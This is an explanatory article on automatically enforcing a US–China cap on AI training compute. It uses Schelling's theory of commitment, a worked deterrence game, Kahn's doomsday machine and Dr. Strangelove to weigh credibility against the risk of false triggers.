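# Automated enforcement of state commitments and the doomsday-machine problem

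## What is automated enforcement, and why is it proposed for limits on AI?

Automated enforcement penalizes detected violations of an agreement without requiring a new human decision each time. Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit how much computing power either may use to train an AI system, and inspectors catch one of them well over the limit. The other state must decide whether to punish the violation. Sanctions would cost its own exporters business, an attack on a data centre could start a war, and the forbidden model would probably survive both because copies are easy to make. The state may therefore prefer to protest and do nothing more, and its rival could have predicted this before cheating.

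A commitment is an act that binds one's own later choices so that others can count on them. Signing a treaty is a fairly weak commitment, because the government keeps its discretion, which is the freedom to decide, after a violation, whether to punish it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up the choice can make a threat more believable. Automated enforcement removes that choice by having a rule or a device impose the penalty, whatever the government of the day would prefer.

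The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would destroy everyone automatically if an enemy crossed a set line. An enemy would have every reason to believe the threat because nobody could stop the machine, but that also means nobody could stop it after a mistake. This doomsday-machine problem also applies, in a weaker form, to much milder devices, including one that only switches off some chips.

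### What a cap would limit

A cap is an agreed limit on AI development, usually on compute, or computing power. Engineers measure compute either as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as operations per second. A cap on training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data, sets the maximum total FLOP for any single training run.

One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and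 keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent in monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI development by other means.

The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. They chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. The ban would apply to training new models, and people could keep using existing ones.

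The trigger is the condition that starts a penalty, together with the device that checks it. A FLOP count is a convenient condition because a meter can check it. The research restrictions are a poor one because someone has to judge whether a piece of work advances toward superintelligence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, counted checking the research ban among the plan's weak points. An automatic penalty could therefore plausibly enforce the compute limits in such an agreement, but much less plausibly the research restrictions.

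A fixed compute cap would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²² three years later, well under the cap. Unless the research ban stops this progress, someone has to keep lowering the cap, and an automatic trigger would not remove their discretion over where to set it.

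### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcers have to do five things between a violation and the end of its punishment. A machine or a fixed rule could replace people in any one of these tasks without changing the other four.

| Step | Done by people | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Inspectors visit a data centre and read its logs | A meter on the chips counts operations and reports the total |
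| Attribute | Intelligence agencies work out who is behind a hidden cluster | A register ties each chip to a responsible state |
| Decide | A government or council weighs the evidence and chooses | A rule written in advance: over the cap, the penalty starts |
| Penalise | Officials draw up and apply sanctions | Chips stop working, or tariffs rise on a set date |
| Restore | Diplomats negotiate an end to the penalty | The penalty lapses after a set number of clean inspections |

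Enforcement can be partly automated. A speed camera detects a speeding car and reads its number plate, but in many places an official checks the picture before a fine is sent. A treaty can instead leave detection to human inspectors and include a clause that brings sanctions into force automatically once they report a violation.

Enforcement is automated if a rule, rather than a person, determines the response to a violation. If sensors find the violation and a president then chooses what to do, only the monitoring is automated, and the original problem remains. A system in which human inspectors certify a violation and the penalty then follows by rule counts as automated enforcement, even though people do most of the work. Such a system can still leave room for discretion, because inspectors who know that their finding will trigger a severe penalty may hesitate to make it.

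Scher and colleagues let people decide whether to impose a penalty. In their outline, coalition members "can employ" the agreed measures and "could escalate" beyond them. Automated penalties would be an addition to a plan like theirs.

For a state calculating whether to violate an agreement, the expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of getting caught times the chance that the other side then acts. If inspectors would catch half of all violations and the injured state would act on a fifth of those, the expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty. Automating the decision to act raises the chance of a response toward one but doesn't change the chance of getting caught, so the expected penalty rises toward half of the full penalty.

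Attribution tends to get less attention than it deserves. The company that runs a training job need not own the chips or be in the same country as them. When the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, it included chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a firm from one state breaks the cap using machines located in a second state and owned by a company from a third, a rule to punish the violator does not specify whom to punish.

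### Three kinds of penalty

The first kind of penalty is to shut down the violator's own chips, for instance by building them to run only with a permission that expires. This penalty is the best suited to automation because it targets what the cap limits, does little harm to the punishing state, and can be reversed by restarting the chips. But it works only if the violator accepted the mechanism beforehand and has left it intact. Scher described chips that help police their own use as something like the gold standard, but said the obstacle is that the adversary is a state and owns the chips. Remote shutdown faces the same obstacle.

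Economic sanctions are the second kind. Scher groups them with visa bans and asset freezes and takes North Korea as the precedent, since UN Security Council resolutions require every member state to apply all three. Scher's slide showed a map of countries that had broken those sanctions, although Scher said in the talk that there had been a good deal of compliance. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons throughout. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, which tempts its government to let a violation pass. A law or treaty can make sanctions start by default, but customs officers and banks still have to carry them out.

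The third is sabotage or force. Scher treats the destruction of AI infrastructure as a last resort and cites two attacks on Iran by the United States and Israel: the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed centrifuges, and the air strikes in the summer of 2025. Automating this kind of enforcement would come closest to Kahn's machine, because an error would mean an unprovoked attack.

A milder response than any of these is closer inspection, of the kind that Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. If a trigger only sent in more inspectors, a mistake would do little harm, but the trigger would also be a weak deterrent.

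The precedents are limited because Iran and North Korea are far weaker than the states that punished them. For a cap on AI, the hard case is the United States punishing China, or China punishing the United States, and sanctions or strikes between those two would be very different.

### Why the question arises for AI

Automated enforcement is proposed partly because a state could go from compliance to violation between one diplomatic meeting and the next. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain why MIRI's draft allows clusters of that size. A thousand would need about a month. A data centre with 50,000, which Scher compares to a town in its electricity use, would need about 14 hours in theory and rather longer in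 practice, because the work can't be divided perfectly among the chips.

Still, exceeding such a low cap would not by itself give anyone a superintelligence. The same data centre would need about two months for a run a hundred times over the cap. That is enough time for a government to decide what to do, if it wants to, although better algorithms would shorten it. On these numbers, the case for automation depends less on the need to react at machine speed than on the worry that governments will not act at all.

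An agreement's "breakout time", the time between a state's decision to defy it and its success, depends on what the agreement lets states keep. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan makes this time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. An agreement that allows states to keep their chips therefore depends more on its penalties.

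Cheating on limits on AI could also bring large gains. Scher compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals that states agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The ratio means little, because one figure is the size of a market and the other is a company's valuation, but AI is plainly worth more. It is also hard to ban dangerous AI and keep the benefits, because more powerful systems are both more useful and more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a gap that small, a secret project that ran for a year could change who is ahead.

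A serious counterargument, from Scher, is that superintelligence is self-destructive in a way that nuclear weapons are not. On this view, a state that builds one it cannot control dies along with everyone else, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. If both governments believed this, a cap would need little enforcement. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Automatic penalties matter most when both states are worried enough to sign but at least one still suspects that the other would risk building one anyway.

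Finally, no court can force the great powers to comply, as regulators and judges can with a company that breaks a domestic rule. The United States and China can each veto any resolution of the UN Security Council, which gave the North Korean sanctions their legal force. MIRI's draft would put the agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the same two states, so if one of them cheated, the accused state would hold half the seats. The two states could not rely on trust either, since Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. A penalty that needs no vote therefore looks attractive, but the rivals would have to agree on who builds and maintains the trigger.

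### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no cap on AI training in force between them, and they have announced nothing that would create one. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the trade talks of September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

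Late on 25 September the White House announced two more modest results: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), which quotes both versions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out a larger gap, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), though some analysts thought the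 working-level contacts were important.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure detects or penalises violations. If anything, a hotline preserves discretion, because it lets people explain themselves before anyone acts. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency. An incident channel would fit near the start of that process.

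No next step is in sight. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

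## Why would giving up the choice to punish make a threat believable?

Schelling's theory of commitment gives one reason a government might want to give up the choice to punish. If a rival can see that the government would rather not punish, keeping the choice mostly allows the government to back down, so the rival has less reason to believe the threat. "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

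The essay explains the idea with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer who swears never to go above $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The buyer gains by making some of their own options worse. Any higher price would now cost them over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, so they really would refuse to pay it, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

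Some threats are believable even if the threatener keeps the choice to punish. A country that threatens to fight if invaded is only saying what it would want to do anyway. Schelling was interested in threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, before or after the event, because doing so would hurt both sides. A threat to punish a rival for breaking an AI cap could well be of that kind.

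### A game worked backwards

In this game, State A decides whether to break the cap, and State B then decides whether to punish. The numbers are illustrative, and each state prefers higher ones.

| What happens | State A gets | State B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 0 | 0 |
| A breaks the cap and B lets it pass | +5 | −5 |
| A breaks the cap and B punishes | −10 | −8 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting with the last choice. Once A has broken the cap, B loses 5 if it does nothing and 8 if it punishes, so it lets the breach pass. A can work this out in advance, so it expects 0 from complying and +5 from cheating. A therefore cheats and B ends up with −5, even if B threatened punishment beforehand.

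Now suppose that before A moves, B installs a device that imposes the penalty after any breach, and that for the moment we assume it catches every one. A would get 0 by complying and −10 by breaching, so it complies, and B gets 0. B is 5 points better off because it can no longer withhold the penalty, even though it would have preferred to withhold it after a breach. Since A complies, the penalty B wanted to avoid is never imposed.

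The result depends on B's reluctance to punish. If punishing left B with −4 instead of −8, B would choose to punish and would need no device. The game also assumes that each state knows the other's payoffs. A real government would be unsure how much its rival minded punishing, and that doubt might deter a cautious government without any machine.

### Bridges, tripwires and steering wheels

An old way to commit to a fight is to destroy one's own means of retreat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy can no longer advance in the hope that the army will leave, and must decide whether to attack troops that have to fight. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, similarly moved many of his best soldiers to the island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire.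 This also bound the United States, which had no great wish to fight over Quemoy but would probably have had to rescue the troops.

Tripwire troops leave a government able to back out of its commitment but make backing out very damaging. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. No American government could have ignored their deaths, so the Soviet Union had to treat an attack on the city as an attack on the United States.

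The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disagree with Schelling. In *Tripped Up About Tripwires* (Poast, Reiter and Hodges, 2021), a discussion on the website War on the Rocks, they argue that small deployments do not deter aggression. The Soviet Union never seized West Berlin, but it may have held back for reasons other than the tripwire. This kind of tripwire also leaves the choice to retaliate with the president, who could still have decided, after the soldiers had died, that a wider war would be worse.

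The best-known image of giving up that discretion in this literature comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, where the other can see it, can no longer swerve. Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe this, saying that the committed side leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision.

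Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply the image to automated nuclear launch. A state can make its nuclear threats more believable by delegating authority to officers, making public threats or keeping weapons on high alert, but in each case somebody still has to decide to fire. A computer would follow its program even if firing had become irrational. Even this would not remove human choice completely, because people would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

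A rule can have some of the same effect without a machine. Schelling cites a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 likewise required soldiers to regard any sign of surrender, from any source, as enemy propaganda. Both governments seem to have been thinking mainly of discipline and morale, but an invader who knew about the orders would have had less hope of frightening a cabinet into surrendering. Schelling thought such arrangements could help to deter but could also be quite dangerous.

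### When a risk is enough

B can deter A without making punishment certain. Let *p* be the chance that A suffers the penalty if it breaks the cap. Cheating then brings A an average of 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*, which is less than the 0 from complying when *p* is greater than one-third. Schelling's general rule is that the chance of punishment has to exceed 1/(1 + X), where X is the loss from being punished divided by the gain from getting away with it. Here X is 2. If the punished state got −20 instead of −10, X would be 4 and a chance of just over one-fifth would be enough.

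This chance depends on detection as well as the decision to punish. If inspectors catch half of all violations and a fifth of those are punished, as assumed earlier, A faces only a 10% chance of the penalty and will cheat. Automating the response raises that chance to 50%, which is enough to deter A. But if inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, even a perfectly reliable device would not deter A unless the penalty were heavier.

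One reason for B to threaten only a risk of punishment is that threats sometimes fail for reasons the threatener can't control. The rival may misunderstand the warning, or its leaders may want the forbidden thing far more than anyone thought. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A will break the cap no matter what. If punishment is certain, B's average loss is 0.8. If the chance of punishment is just over one-third, the loss is about 0.6, and A is still deterred in the other 90% of cases. Large threats also do more damage when they are carried out by accident. In Schelling's example, a watchdog fierce enough to stop trespassers may bite people who are not trespassing.

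Schelling developed the idea furthest in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". It is about nuclear war, where the full threat is so terrible that nobody believes it. Telling an enemy "we may retaliate" does not solve the problem, because the enemy then knows that the decision is still open and can guess how a sane government would decide. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control.

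In the chapter, Schelling imagines a small box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain combination comes up. Its owner shows the enemy that nobody can stop the box until the enemy gives way. The owner has to accept a small daily risk of war, but never has to choose war itself. Schelling thought real crises worked rather like this. Troop movements, alerts and limited wars all raise the chance that events will get out of hand, and a state may take such steps partly for that reason. This is what he meant by brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, and on which both sides may slip.

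A random penalty for breaking an AI cap would be easy to build but hard to make credible. If a breach went unpunished, observers could not tell whether the random draw had spared the violator or the threat had been a bluff, so both states would have to inspect the mechanism beforehand. Randomness is also less necessary here than in nuclear deterrence. In Schelling's model, a one-third chance of a large penalty has the same effect as a certain penalty one-third the size. Tariffs and chip shutdowns can be scaled down in a way that nuclear war cannot, so a state that thought the full penalty excessive could usually threaten a smaller one.

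### What the other side has to see and believe

A commitment deters only if the other side can see and understand it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is a needless surrender of flexibility. Its terms must also be clear, because both sides will look for a way out if punishment would hurt them both. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme to rebuild Europe, announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The threat was not very plausible because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

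This is a reason to attach a threat to something measurable, even if the measure is a little arbitrary. Schelling's example is to penalise carrying a weapon rather than using it. A FLOP count is similarly arbitrary, since people fear a dangerous system rather than a number of operations. The drawback of a sharp line is that people can test it gradually. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, dangles its feet, then stands up, then wades. A state could test a cap in a similar way by keeping runs just below the limit or cutting one large run into pieces that each look legal.

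To deter an action, a threat must also come before the other side has taken it or bound itself to take it. If the other side is already bound to go ahead, a new threat only guarantees that both will suffer. A trigger that B installed after A had trained its forbidden model would be too late to prevent that model, although it might deter the next one.

The hardest condition is probably that the commitment must hold even after it has failed to deter. Once A has broken the cap, there is nothing left to gain from the threat itself. In the worked game, switching the device off at that moment would make A 15 points better off and B 3 points better off. The rival governments would then share an interest in stopping the penalty, and A could plausibly get help from the state that built the device. Schelling saw the same flaw in the house buyer's bet, because the seller can find the third party and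 offer a small sum to cancel it. Bank vaults with time locks avoid this problem because the staff cannot open them early for anybody, as do trucks with a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock. An automatic penalty that either government could cancel with a telephone call would be much more like the bet than like these examples.

Finally, a threat has to come with a promise not to punish compliance. As Schelling points out, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply, and if it fears attack it may have a reason to strike first. If the penalty in the game takes 15 points from A whether or not A has cheated, A complies only if cheating would raise its chance of punishment by more than one-third. Raising the chance of punishment equally in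 both cases would not give A more reason to comply.

Under a cap on AI, A would want proof that B had given up both the power to forgive a breach and the power to punish without cause. If a device had to shut down A's chips after a breach, but B could also trigger it at will, B could blackmail A even if A complied with the cap.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which means stopping a rival from starting something, from "compellence", which means making it act or give something up. Compellence is generally harder because it needs a deadline, a clear statement of what would count as enough, and a believable promise that the pressure will then end. A penalty for exceeding the cap is meant to deter. If the penalty is supposed to continue until the violator deletes its new model, it becomes an attempt to compel, and the rule would have to specify how to confirm that no copies remained.

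### If both sides commit at once

If committing first wins, both sides will want to be first. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. Whoever makes an offer with those words wins the bargain, because the other person can only accept or walk away. But if the two bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and they can end up committed to incompatible prices with no sale possible. The equivalent in the game of chicken is both drivers throwing out their steering wheels.

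The race can perversely give an advantage to a negotiator who cannot receive messages, because news of the other side's commitment will never arrive in time to stop that negotiator from making one. But Schelling noted that the fear of a double commitment is a reason to hold back. After a clash, both sides would like to undo their commitments, but they may fail to agree on how, because each way of doing so favours one of them.

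An American trigger and a Chinese trigger that enforced the same cap would not clash, because each would act only if the other state breached it. A race is more likely while the two states are still arguing over the terms. Washington might build a trigger that penalises any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Beijing binds itself to retaliate against any penalty on a run below 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then set off the American trigger and then the Chinese one, even if both governments would have preferred to compromise on the number. It would be safer to settle the limit and the definition of a violation before either side builds anything it can't stop.

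### Could a state do without the machine?

Schelling showed why automatic threats could work but did not think the United States should rely on them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in unison. Schelling granted that such displays might intimidate somebody, but he thought a country with America's defence budget ought to be able to arrange a persuasive sequence of responses instead.

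Experiments provide limited evidence that automating a threat makes it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants read different versions of a Russian threat against NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to back down, whether or not a machine would carry them out. All three studies found some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more credible or more effective, but the results were somewhat inconsistent. Participants were responding to a written scenario about nuclear war, so the findings are only loosely relevant to an AI cap. Still, they suggest that a state could gain a good deal of credibility just by spelling out what it will punish and how.

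In the worked game, B scores only 3 points less by punishing the breach than by doing nothing. Anything that lowers B's score for doing nothing by more than 3 points would therefore make B's threat credible without a device.

Concern for reputation may make a threat believable. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can because it has many later claims to think about. States have later disputes to think about too. If B would lose 5 points from a second breach, B should punish the first whenever doing so makes the second more than 60 percentage points less likely. Schelling explained much of America's Cold War policy in this way, arguing that the United States had to react in one place so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another.

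Sceptics reply that governments in a crisis judge an opponent mainly by its present power and interests, and much less by what it did in earlier quarrels. If so, China would learn little from American firmness over steel tariffs about whether the United States would enforce an AI cap. No state has yet punished a great power for breaking such a cap, so there is no directly relevant record. A reputation can also become a burden. The United States ended up defending Quemoy partly because abandoning it under pressure would have looked weak, and Schelling thought the country might have preferred not to have that commitment.

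Domestic politics may supply the missing penalty for backing down. According to the theory of "audience costs", associated with the political scientist James Fearon, leaders who abandon a public threat lose support at home. A rival who knows this has more reason to believe the threat. There is some evidence for this. Schwartz and Horowitz cite survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not for abandoning ambiguous ones.

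The same result shows that leaders can avoid being bound by keeping their threats vague, which Schwartz and Horowitz note they have often done to preserve their flexibility. Leaders can also reinterpret an old promise. When the Berlin Wall went up, the American government argued that its essential rights had not been violated, which persuaded some people and disappointed others. Audience costs may also be less available to some governments than to others. Schelling observed that public opinion may bind a democratic government differently from a totalitarian one. American officials might find it hard to judge what Xi would lose at home by letting a violation pass, especially if the Chinese public never heard about it.

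Another objection applies to the whole approach, including machines. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), an essay on Schelling's theory of bargaining, treats the approach as typical of an American habit of relying on technical fixes and military strength instead of political insight and diplomacy. The objection has some merit. In the game, B's reluctance to punish is a fixed number and an obstacle to get around. In practice, a government may hold back because it doubts that the violation was deliberate or thinks a quiet conversation would work better, and it may be right. An automatic penalty would override these good reasons for restraint as well as bad ones.

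When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, a gentler way to make a large threat believable is to break it into a series of small ones, as Schelling suggested. A country that misuses some of its foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all of it, because doing so would hurt both sides so much. A threat to cut the aid slightly after each misuse is easy to believe, and a few cuts will convince a doubter with little harm to either side. The two sides can build trust in each other's promises in the same way, by each risking a little and seeing whether the other keeps its word. This approach could partly work for an AI cap. A training run far above the limit would last for weeks, so the other state could impose a mild penalty when the run passed the cap and heavier ones as it continued.

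This works only as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and value future cooperation more than what they could gain by cheating now. If a government believed that one secret run would put it permanently ahead, its reputation, its next negotiation and a schedule of small penalties would do little to deter it. Only a penalty that arrived before the run was finished would be likely to change its mind.

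## What is a doomsday machine, and how close did the Soviet Union come to building one?

A doomsday machine is the most extreme form of the self-binding that Schelling described, because the penalty is the end of humanity and nobody can call it off. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), the physicist Leo Szilard described a forerunner on American radio in February 1950. He imagined hydrogen bombs that would cover the world in radioactive dust, which a country close to defeat could threaten to set off to halt an invasion. A government would still have had to carry out that threat. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, described a machine in which a computer would carry it out instead.

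### Kahn's machine and why he rejected it

Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth, and bury it thousands of feet down, out of enemy reach. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn meant this as a caricature, as Air Force Magazine explained when it reprinted parts of the chapter as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He wanted to show readers what a machine based on the usual view at the time, that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total, would look like.

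According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine meets most of these criteria very well. Nothing is more frightening than extinction, no enemy could bribe or bomb the computer into stopping, and anyone can understand the threat. The machine would cost a fraction of one year's American defence spending. Kahn was willing to suppose that it would keep accidents and miscalculations to a minimum, although he noted that coding errors were an important technical worry.

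The machine fails the last test because, Kahn wrote, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically" if deterrence fails for any reason. He also objected to restoring human control, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He doubted that any Western government would spend billions of dollars to give them that power.

Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, an online collection of quotations, includes a passage in which Kahn imagines a weapon that makes deterrence more reliable but multiplies the possible deaths by ten, to one or two billion. He thought the United States would seriously consider a system that deterred less but did less harm when it failed. The new weapon would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the chance of war to less than a tenth of what it was before.

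Kahn also described a choice between two defence systems. One was invulnerable but carried a 1% risk of starting a war by accident, while the other was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter, most people preferred the second. If both wars would be equally bad, that preference makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of a clever attack below 1%. People may also object more to a war that their own side starts by mistake.

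Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" is closer to treaty enforcement. The United States would publish a detailed criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and would give the machine's computer enough information about world affairs to detect violations. Any violation would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. This is the same double-commitment problem as in the case of two incompatible prices for a house, but with a much worse result.

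The second machine would also need much better judgment than the first, because a breach of a long code of conduct is harder to identify than five nuclear explosions. Kahn warned elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, that evidence of cheating on an arms treaty is likely to be somewhat ambiguous. The violator can exploit this by accusing the other side of fabricating the evidence or of having cheated first. A computer enforcing the code would have to settle such disputes by itself.

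A third device, the "Homicide Pact Machine", would automatically destroy the two enemies but not everybody else. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form. He observed that officials found it easier to accept because the enemy's weapons, rather than their own, would kill them. He considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Kahn had been wary of discussing the doomsday machine in case some colonel tried to order one. Almost everyone rejected the idea, except for a worrying number of scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as strong as possible. Aside from morality and politics, he explained this rejection mainly by how much both superpowers had to lose. That reason may not apply to a poorer or more desperate state, and Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's worry that such states would eventually acquire advanced weapons too.

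### What *Dr. Strangelove* added

Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows a doomsday machine going wrong. Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn after discussing it with him, according to Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. In the film, an American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has just installed a doomsday machine. As Slate describes it, the machine will set off some 50 cobalt-jacketed hydrogen bombs if sensors detect a nuclear attack on Soviet soil, and the fallout will make the Earth uninhabitable for 93 years. One bomber gets through and triggers the machine.

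In the film, Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, protests that the machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. The ambassador explains that it was due to be announced at the party congress on Monday. Strangelove's objection matches Schelling's condition that the other side must be able to see a commitment. Until the announcement, the Soviet government was running the full risk of an accident without any deterrent effect.

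The other, less obvious flaw is that the machine retaliates for an attack regardless of who ordered it. In the film, its sensors correctly detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but the American government, which the threat was supposed to deter, had not decided to attack and was trying to stop the bombers. Better sensors would not have helped, since they could measure only the explosion. A device that enforced an AI cap could fail in the same way. If a company secretly broke the cap against its government's wishes, even a perfectly accurate meter would start a penalty against the state.

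### How reliable would the trigger have to be?

We can quantify the doomsday-machine problem with the game from the previous section. State B ended up with −5 without a device and 0 with one that caught every breach. Now suppose the device has a chance *q* of imposing the penalty when no violation took place, and that B then loses the same 8 points as it would for a real violation. B's average result with the device is −8*q*, which is better than −5 only if *q* is less than 5/8.

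In general, the device pays B only if

*q* < *L* / *D*

where *L* is the loss that the device prevents and *D* is the damage that a false trigger does to B. A penalty that costs B 8 points passes even if it goes off wrongly 62% of the time. If the penalty costs B 1,000 points, the chance of a false trigger has to stay below 0.5%. For Kahn's machine *D* is the whole human race, so almost no error rate would be low enough.

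These thresholds are generous. They are based on the assumption that A would certainly have cheated without the device. If A had only a 20% chance of cheating, *L* would fall from 5 to 1 and the limits would tighten to 12.5% and 0.1%. The thresholds also cover the whole life of the agreement, so a 0.5% chance spread over 20 years allows about one false trigger in 4,000 years. Finally, they reflect only B's interests. A would lose 10 points each time the device punished it wrongly, and would surely want a much lower error rate before signing.

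B also incurs *D* if A cheats despite the device, so the probability of that has to be added, roughly, to *q*. Kahn had this in mind when he insisted on considering the consequences of failure even for a machine that deterred as well as possible.

A larger penalty therefore needs a separate justification. In the game, a guaranteed loss of 10 points is enough to make A comply. Raising the loss to 1,000 points would not deter A any more effectively, but it would make every mistake far more harmful if B shared the damage.

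### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners in the early 1980s feared that an American surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order a reply. The Soviet Union would then have lost its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The fear grew after the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983. Thompson reports that Kremlin planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact.

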